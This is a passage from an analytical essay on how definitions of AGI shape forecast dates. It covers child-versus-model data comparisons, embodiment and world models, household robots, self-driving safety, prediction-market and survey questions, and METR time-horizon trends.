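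Other people's estimates differ even more. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), a blog post, estimates that the human brain receives 474 kilobits a second. In 2024 the Caltech biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while people act on only about ten, whether they are typing or playing a video game. The last column shows the total for each rate over the same 16,000 hours.

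| Estimate | Rate | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister, gathered by the senses | 125 MB/s | 7,200 TB |
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 MB/s | 1,150 TB |
| LeCun, later version | 2 MB/s | 115 TB |
| *On the efficiency of human intelligence* | 59 kB/s | 3.4 TB |
| Zheng and Meister, used in behaviour | 10 bits/s | 72 MB |

Estimates of how much visual information a child has taken in differ by a factor of 100 million, depending on where in the nervous system one measures it. The total can therefore be far more or far less than the amount of information a language model has read.

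Raw bytes are also a poor measure of learning. Without compression, a camera pointed at a blank wall for four years would record as many bytes as one carried through a city. LeCun's answer, as Le records it, is that repetition helps, because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs those parts to depend on one another and could learn nothing from pure noise. That is true, but the blank wall is highly repetitive too, and a system could learn little from it. Learning depends on how much there is to find out, which the calculation doesn't measure.

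Measured in words, though, a language model learns from far more data than a child does. *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately uses a high estimate of the speech a child hears by age four. At 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, the total is about 105 million words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had roughly 190,000 times as much language. Since children learn to speak from so much less, they must have some other advantage, which could be their senses, their bodies or the design of their brains.

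A reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on why machines need so much data, suggests that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain are visual. If so, a child born blind would receive about one terabyte of sensory data by LeCun's count. Blind children may crawl and walk later than others, but they grow up to be lawyers, programmers and parents. So the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent, although blind children still learn through touch, hearing and movement.

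Machines also have plenty of visual data. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so half an hour of uploads nearly equals a four-year-old's waking life. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, trained on more than a million hours of video, about sixty times what the child has seen, but it has nothing like a child's abilities. LeCun's best argument is therefore about how systems learn from what they see, and his figures in terabytes add little to it.

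### What integrated senses involve

According to the forecast, human equivalence requires senses that work together. A model that only accepts several kinds of file doesn't meet that requirement. Part of this is applying what is learned through one sense to another, as when someone feels a key in a coat pocket and knows what it will look like.

People have to learn the connection between sight and touch. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues studied five children in India who had just gained sight through surgery. The children could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but at first they could hardly recognize by sight a shape they had only felt. Those tested again had improved greatly within days. This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests a mind with one well-developed sense can quickly connect another to it.

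The other part is a loop in which a creature acts, senses the result and adjusts. Held had studied it with Alan Hein in 1963, using pairs of kittens that they otherwise kept in the dark. One kitten walked around a carousel in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kittens that had walked judged depth normally, but those that had been carried didn't put out their paws when lowered towards a table and didn't avoid an apparent drop. They recovered after a few days of running freely.

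Like the kitten in the basket, a model that learns from internet video sees movement it didn't cause. Another reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a similar point about text. People can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pre-training mostly studies what others did. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own attempts, but usually in code or mathematics, where each attempt takes few resources.

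The kittens show that action matters for controlling movement, but not that it matters for thinking in general. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, never walk, and the most severely affected never sit up unaided. When Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested children with the disease in 2002, their general intelligence was in the normal range. Normal intelligence evidently doesn't require exploring the world on foot. But the study doesn't show that it can develop without a body, because these children had senses, some movement and people to talk to.

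### World models

LeCun thinks machines should learn to predict what their actions will do. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe a world model as a rule $P$ that takes the present state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

The system can then plan by trying out different series of actions inside the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Moravec foresaw a similar ability in 1991. His robot cook would rehearse making beef Stroganoff in simulation and learn there not to bang its elbow on a cabinet. LeCun thinks this ability matters for safety as well as skill. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

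The difficulty is deciding what to predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but no system can do that for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It uses a network called an encoder, $E$, to turn each frame $x$ into a shorter description, and predicts the next description instead of the next frame. In a version that includes actions, training reduces the error

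$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert$$

The encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf beside a road, and keep the approaching car. But if $E$ gave the same description for every frame, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. Designers need extra measures to prevent this failure, which they call collapse.

Mahmoud Assran and colleagues tested the approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). After the million hours of video, they trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Then they used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, giving it pictures of the result they wanted. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. That success with so little robot data supports LeCun's view that watching helps with doing. But each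 action took about 16 seconds to plan, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position.

LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs said the company was still researching and building, and that he gave no product plans or dates. AMI has so far given outsiders little evidence to judge whether its method beats the alternatives.

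Its rivals have released more, mostly systems that generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a single model trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. This is closer to shared learning across kinds of input than attaching a camera to a language model. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released PAN 2 in November. The model takes a scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what might happen next, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Like JEPA, it predicts changes in an internal description, but it then turns the prediction back into images that people can compare with reality.

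Odyssey, a Californian company, has tried to connect such a model to machines. According to Inc. Russia, the company claims that its Odyssey-3 model controlled several robot arms after a few tens of hours of demonstrations, and that the arms corrected failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. A controller trained on about two hours of one video game also worked in another without further training. These are signs of the transfer that AlphaZero lacked. However, the report gives no success rate for the arms, and the company says the public preview needs more work before it can be used in robotics.

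Odyssey's headline score on a test of physical prediction shows why such claims need checking. The company reported 66.1 for a single run in which it generated eight videos per problem and a selection method chose one. Without selection, the average over four runs was 63.4. The difference is small, but a robot carrying a full saucepan can't perform the task eight times and keep only the best result.

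### Robots in unfamiliar homes

*Narrow vs General AI* (Doherty, 2016), a post for a chip company, listed unpacking a dishwasher, changing the beds and putting the shopping away as chores that no robot could do. By the end of 2025, companies had filmed robots loading a dishwasher, making a bed and putting groceries in a fridge. The films show that robots have managed these tasks, but not how often they fail or what happens in a different kitchen.

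Most of these robots use a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots. The resulting model turns camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into movements. The company Physical Intelligence tested one called π0.5 in homes it had not been trained in. Its performance rose with the number of homes in its training data, and with about a hundred homes it came close to a version trained in the test home itself. Training on pictures and text from the internet also helped, especially with unfamiliar objects.

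A later version, π*0.6, learned from its own attempts as well as from human demonstrations and corrections. This more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. The kitten that moved itself around the carousel also had the advantage of learning from its own actions, unlike the one carried in the basket.

Reliability over a whole chore is harder to reach. In a 2025 competition called BEHAVIOR, entrants tried fifty household tasks in simulated homes, and the winner earned about 26% of the available credit, which included marks for partly finished tasks. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a robot succeeds at each step 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a ten-step chore in

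$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

of attempts. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time. Learning to notice a dropped plate and pick it up may therefore be worth more than a better first grasp.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, believes that the leading projects lack the right data altogether. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that people depend on them constantly. Someone with numbed fingertips can struggle to pick up and strike a match even when they can see it clearly. Yet several companies hope to teach robots mainly from videos of people at work, which don't record what the people's hands felt. Brooks argues that speech and image recognition systems had decades of good recordings to learn from, while engineers barely know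 how to record touch, let alone in bulk.

Surgical robots are a partial counterexample to Brooks's view that dexterity depends on touch. Surgeons have used them for delicate operations for more than twenty years, mostly with little or no sense of touch through the controls, so a skilled operator can compensate for a great deal by sight. But those surgeons had handled objects all their lives before using the robots. Brooks may be right that a system needs touch to learn dexterity, even if it could later manage without it. If he is, robots should improve sooner at carrying boxes than at tying shoelaces.

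### Driving

Driving has produced better evidence, because cars travel on public roads and crashes leave records. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of this service with human driving in the same areas. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

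The study supports Narayanan's statement that self-driving cars are already much safer than people, with two qualifications. First, the company analysed its own fleet, although it used crash reports that regulators require and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Second, American drivers cause only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance studied. The study therefore provides strong evidence about injuries but very little about deaths.

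The engineers' scale of automation addresses the separate question of where a car can drive itself. At level 4, it can do so within set limits, such as a mapped city in suitable weather. At level 5, it can drive anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Waymo's service is level 4, and no one has built a level 5 car.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how those limits can matter. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some request confirmation from remote staff. With lights out across the city, the requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. Human drivers were also slow and confused that night, but they could proceed without waiting for confirmation.

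### Musk and LeCun, 22 November 2026

Two days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, television presenter and poker player Liv Boeree joked on X that a nineteenth-century question about a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Elon Musk replied that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far surpass people and technological progress accelerates sharply. He didn't say which model he meant or offer any evidence beyond the proof, El Cronista (2026) reports.

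LeCun replied a few hours later that we have superintelligence but not level 5 driving, even though Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that we have no robots that come close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training", and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He had been making the driving comparison well before the proof, as Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* records.

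One of three user replies quoted by NDTV said that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The objection is fair, and LeCun's own calculation about four-year-olds strengthens it, because it treats every waking hour as training data. To be consistent, he has to count the teenager's years of seeing too. Twenty hours is also optimistic, since many American states require 50 hours of supervised practice, and teenagers still have far more fatal crashes per mile than older drivers.

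A stronger version of his argument is that a teenager's earlier experience transfers to driving, even though nearly all of it was of something else. A critic of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that no known method could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, the critic adds, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo did. The essay's author replied that part of the obstacle is the size of computer that fits in a car, and gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from some two years of varied driving. Neither claims that anyone has shown this.

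Another user told LeCun that the "level 5" label was irrelevant because superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying customers. Both are right, because LeCun is talking about breadth and the critic about performance. A Waymo taxi is a good example of narrow AI because it can be safer than a human driver on the streets it covers but unable to drive anywhere else.

The third user said that LeCun sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". Developers quickly fixed that failure and many others like it. Driving has taken much longer, and there are still no level 5 cars more than fifteen years after Waymo began testing on public roads. But self-driving has improved enormously in that time, so the absence of level 5 cars today is a poor guide to how long they will take.

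LeCun's post works as an answer to Musk if superintelligence means surpassing people at everything, since a proof in number theory can't show that a machine has done so. It works less well against the narrower idea that machines may soon surpass people at mental work, which Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* attributes in part to Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta. Wang expects AI to automate much of scientific research, and a system could do a good deal of research without knowing how to park a car.

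### Whether mental work depends on physical experience

Physical tasks need some kind of body, but there is little sign so far that physical experience makes a system better at other tasks. GPT-4 got similar exam results with and without vision. In 2023 Danny Driess and colleagues at Google built PaLM-E by training language models further on images and robot tasks. The smallest version lost 87% of its performance at generating language, and the largest lost about 4%. Training on general images and text, however, more than doubled performance on some robot tasks.

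Sensory experience may matter more when words are scarce. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found in 2023 that pictures helped small models learn word meanings from limited text, but that the advantage faded as the amount of text increased. A child who has heard a few million words may need to see a dog to learn the word "dog" in a way that a model trained on millions of documents about dogs does not.

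Some researchers expect physical experience to help with higher-level thinking. According to ITHome, Tom Zahavy of DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and will need to run embodied simulations to develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. This is plausible for physics, given Einstein's habit of imagining himself chasing a beam of light. It is harder to defend for mathematics now that a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though a person chose the direction.

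Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical abilities separate cleanly. The last of the four fallacies she identifies is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, and so could exist apart from the body, emotions and social life that shaped it. She is describing human intelligence, and a machine could reach similar results by another route, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But her doubt still applies to the line between cognitive and physical tasks. An architect can do nearly all of a design on a computer, yet has to judge whether a staircase will be tiring to climb or a cupboard door will hit someone's knees. If models prove reliably worse at such work than at law or programming, then physical experience matters even for jobs that a machine could do without a body.

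## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast date

Rewording a forecasting question about AGI can move the predicted date by decades, even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. The date depends partly on whether the definition includes physical work, but often more on how well the system must perform and on how many tasks.

### How a question becomes a date

Somebody first writes resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast question has come true. Forecasters then say how likely that is by various years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how this works in the surveys of AI researchers that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's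 answers and then combines the curves. If $F_i(y)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the event happening by year $y$, the simplest way to combine $n$ people is to average them:

$$F(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(y)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F(y)$ reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, although two of the three would put the 50% point earlier. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement, so another reasonable method could produce a different year from the same answers.

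A median alone also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. On the public forecasting website Metaculus, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* once had a median of November 2031, with a quarter of the probability before June 2027 and another quarter after April 2042.

### Weak and general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. For the easier one, on "weakly general AI", Metaculus (2023) requires a single system that can pass four tests, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

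- Hold a text conversation well enough to have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old Turing test contest.
- Score 90% on puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to in a sentence.
- Reach the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

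The harder question is about the first "general AI system". It also has four tests, which only some people could pass:

- Fool expert judges in a two-hour conversation that includes images and sound.
- Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each.
- Solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind that companies use in job interviews.
- Control a robot that can follow written instructions and "satisfactorily assemble" a large scale model of a Ferrari racing car.

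On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The gap is about 50 months, and the model car is the obvious explanation for it. But a system has to pass every test, so the last one it passes sets the date:

$$T_{\text{general}} = \max(T_{\text{conversation}},\ T_{\text{exams}},\ T_{\text{code}},\ T_{\text{robot}})$$

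If AI passes the other three tests by 2028, any further delay comes from the robot test alone. But if judges can still tell the AI from a human in 2032, dropping the robot test would not move the date any earlier than that. Requiring several tests also pushes the date back. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an even chance of passing the conversation test by 2031 and, independently, an even chance of passing the robot test by then. The chance that it passes both by 2031 is only 25%, so the median date for passing both is later than 2031, even though the median for each test alone is 2031.

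In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked from the exam, so a system that knew the subject perfectly might not score 75%. Today's models are so good at exams and programming that the robot requirement probably explains a large part of the gap between the two medians, but nobody can work out its exact share from the medians alone. To measure it, Metaculus would have to run the harder question again without that requirement.

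The forecast date for weakly general AI has also moved surprisingly, becoming 16 months later during a period of very fast progress. In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027. The passing of time could have caused the shift even if forecasters' opinions stayed the same. They had put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026. Once that day passed without a qualifying system, they had to drop that quarter, and the median of what remained was the old 62.5% mark. If the probability was spread evenly between the old median and the old upper quartile, June 2030, that mark falls in November 2028, which is later than the current median.

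It also isn't clear that anyone is trying to pass these tests. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, and no company earns much by playing *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated conditions. Under an older wording of the general AI question, Metaculus would accept a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers, and the question's author and two AI experts would vote on disputes. Forecasters therefore have to predict not only what the technology can do, but also what developers will choose to claim and how the three judges would vote in a dispute.

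*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, uses the same criteria as Metaculus and has shown an expected date of 2036. That date is an average, so a small chance of a very late date can pull it well past the median, and only 23 people had traded on the market. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Only seven people traded on it, which makes it very weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. A company that badly wanted to pass could train a model on exams, interview problems and plastic kits without making it any more general.

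### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks researchers about two milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is full automation of labour, when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which researchers collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

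| Survey taken | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Physical work can't explain the gap, because both milestones include it, and it is hard to see how anything else in the definitions could. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines beat people at every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come first or at the same time, but the researchers put it 56 to 104 years later.

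*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would explain a delay, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, says the researchers were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored this instruction.

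The order of the questions is a better clue to the gap. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, the survey asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job is likely to name a late date. The question about "every task" is more abstract and may not bring any particular job to mind. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had reason to notice the conflict. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest edition, says that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

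A writer can therefore quote the same survey for 2042 to make AGI sound closer or for 2098 to make it sound distant. Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions, which avoids choosing between them but averages answers that contradict each other.

AI Impacts published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all the systems people now argue about. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its names. Even so, the forecast date for every task has moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years.

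### Forecasts for mental work only

One of the most careful forecasts that leaves physical work out of the definition gives a later date than the AI Impacts question about every task, although dropping physical work might be expected to bring the date forward. The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) about AI that would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical panellist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. If that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

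News reports tend to drop the assumption, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. For a panellist who holds both median views,

$$P(\text{AGI by 2050}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

This panellist's 50% date comes only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. (The medians may come from different people, so the sum is only a guide to what the panel thinks.)

The high standard probably explains much of the lateness. A system that beat the best tenth of lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only an average judge or therapist would not count. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and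 actually doing half of them, which he thinks is as likely as not to be under ten years. The same view of the technology could therefore produce dates a decade apart, depending on whether the forecast is for when AI can do the work or when it does.

Researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 were given an even less demanding definition of AGI. According to Playtech, the poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it within three to five. The median forecast was therefore just over two years away, around the end of 2028.

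The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder" instead of AGI. It defines this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In spring 2026, two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had median forecasts of around 2028 and 2030, respectively. The group's next update changed its dates only slightly. The group focuses on coding, a single kind of work, because AI that can write code might speed up the development of better AI.

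| Forecast | What has to be true | Physical work included? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI more valuable for coding than all the company's engineers | No | About 2028 and 2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | No | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks | No | About the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | Four harder tests | A model car | October 2032 |
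| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical job, at the 90th percentile | Hardly any | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation | Yes | 2098 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread in these forecasts, which come from different people at different times. Whether a question requires a system to succeed at everything in some category explains the order of the dates better than whether it involves physical work. All three questions with that requirement are among the four with the latest dates, while the earlier dates mostly come from questions that set a few tests or ask for broad ability. Physical work doesn't fit the order, since the question with a date of 2032 includes a robot and a robot hardly matters in the one with a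 date of 2050.

### Time horizons

Some forecasters start from measured trends instead of asking people for a date. The best-known trend comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

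Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so its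 chart can no longer show how far the newest models have advanced.

The date also depends on how reliably the definition requires a model to succeed. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, a model would succeed on half of month-long tasks about 14 months after Mythos Preview, in the middle of 2027. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, a made-up but realistic value. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about one hour, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Requiring 99% success on month-long tasks would add 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape at such high reliability, which METR has too little data to show.

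METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs, because a computer can usually score the result and nobody changes the instructions halfway through. The people METR timed often didn't know the project beforehand, and an engineer who has worked on the same software for years might need a fraction of the time they took.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations, with over 60,000 judgments in all. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half, while METR's horizon for the best models was under half an hour. By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate had risen only to just over 70%, but METR's horizon had grown several times over. So office tasks started out easier for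 AI than software tasks did, and improvement on them has since looked slower.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at 88% to 97% of most text-based tasks by 2030. Their standard for success is "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below the 90th percentile of professionals, so their forecast is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast date of 2050.

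METR compared different kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system was doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

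The driving figure is the best support in METR's work for the view that physical skills will lag far behind mental ones. But it comes from owners' reports of how long one company's cars drove before a person had to take over, and Waymo's taxis might have given a very different rate. Time horizons are also a poor measure for driving. A four-hour programming task is usually harder than a ten-minute one, but a four-hour drive is mostly the same task as a ten-minute drive, with more chances for something to go wrong.

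### Splitting a forecast into two parts

A forecaster who thinks AGI must match people physically as well as mentally can estimate the two parts separately. Let $C$ mean that AI matches people at cognitive tasks by a given year, and $R$ that robots match them at physical tasks by the same year. Then

$$P(C \text{ and } R) = P(C) \times P(R \mid C)$$

The last term is the probability of $R$ assuming that $C$ happens. These numbers are invented:

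| By the end of | $P(C)$ | $P(R \mid C)$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2035 | 70% | 45% | 32% |
| 2040 | 85% | 60% | 51% |

This forecaster's median is 2030 for cognitive AGI and about 2040 for the full human range. If the forecaster tells one reporter 2030 and another 2040, the two articles will seem to contradict each other even though the forecaster has been consistent.

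It is easy to make a mistake here by multiplying $P(C)$ by the overall chance of $R$. Suppose robots have only a 4% chance of matching people by 2030 if AI hasn't reached human level at cognitive tasks by then. The overall chance of $R$ is then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 12\%$$

and multiplying that by 50% gives 6%, when the right answer is 10%. The mistake treats progress in thinking and progress in robotics as unrelated. They could be related because both benefit from the same chips and money, or because AI that can think well could help to build the robots.

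### Whether capable AI would speed up robotics

People who agree about everything else can still disagree about $P(R \mid C)$. If capable AI raised it to 35%, 65% and 80% for the three years in the table, the median date for the full human range would move from about 2040 to about 2036.

One reason to expect a large effect is that much robotics work already happens on computers. Researchers write control software, build simulators, choose what to reward during training and work out why a robot dropped something. AI can do some of this now. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rewards for training simulated robots on 29 tasks, and its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83% of them. A system as good as the best researchers could run thousands of such projects at once and debug them without breaks.

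But the rest of the work still has to happen in the world. If a share $s$ of the remaining time goes on work that AI can make $k$ times faster, a delay of $T$ years becomes

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

Suppose the delay would be ten years without AI's help, and AI does its share of the work ten times faster. The delay falls to 4.6 years if that share is 60%, but only to 8.2 years if it is 20%. Even an infinitely fast AI would only bring these down to 4 and 8 years. The share therefore matters much more than the AI's speed, and nobody has measured the share.

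Data could be the largest remaining obstacle. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* includes robotics among the fields that AI might help to automate, but warns that automating science requires data that may not be available and real-world experiments. If robots need recordings of touch, as Rodney Brooks believes, an AI doing the research can't produce them by reasoning alone. It could design better sensors or a cheaper way to collect the recordings. A good enough simulator might replace many of them, but a wet towel or a ripe tomato is much harder to simulate than a rigid box.

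Robotics may also speed up without any help from AI researchers. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that the company Generalist claims "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills. An earlier Generalist model improved with more training data and computing, much as language models had. If this trend continues, more spending alone might shorten the delay. The claims come from the company, and a 99% success rate on tasks it has prepared for doesn't show how well its robots would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

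Hardware takes time as well. An AI might design a better robot hand in an afternoon, but somebody has to make the parts, assemble them and test whether the tendons last a month. Making millions of hands requires factories, which take years to build even after the design is finished.

Testing depends heavily on what can go wrong. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less often than a proportion $p$ of the time, its makers need about

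$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

trials in a row without a failure. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 trials. If each is a half-hour chore, a hundred robots could finish in 15 hours, so tests of this kind need not hold anyone up. Driving is very different. Showing that a car does no worse than the American rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 230 million miles without a single death, roughly four times the distance in the Waymo study. A major change to the software could make some of those miles out of date. A robot that lifts elderly people out of bed would be closer to the car than to the chore.

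Experts disagree about how much AI would speed up AI research, even though that research mostly needs no robots. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a median 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would soon triple, with two years bringing as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% if AI systems could outdo human researchers on month-long projects. The report lists several bottlenecks, including the time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm really helped. This usually takes longer in robotics, because someone also has to reset the physical objects between trials.

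## How earlier forecasts fared and what follows for the next few years

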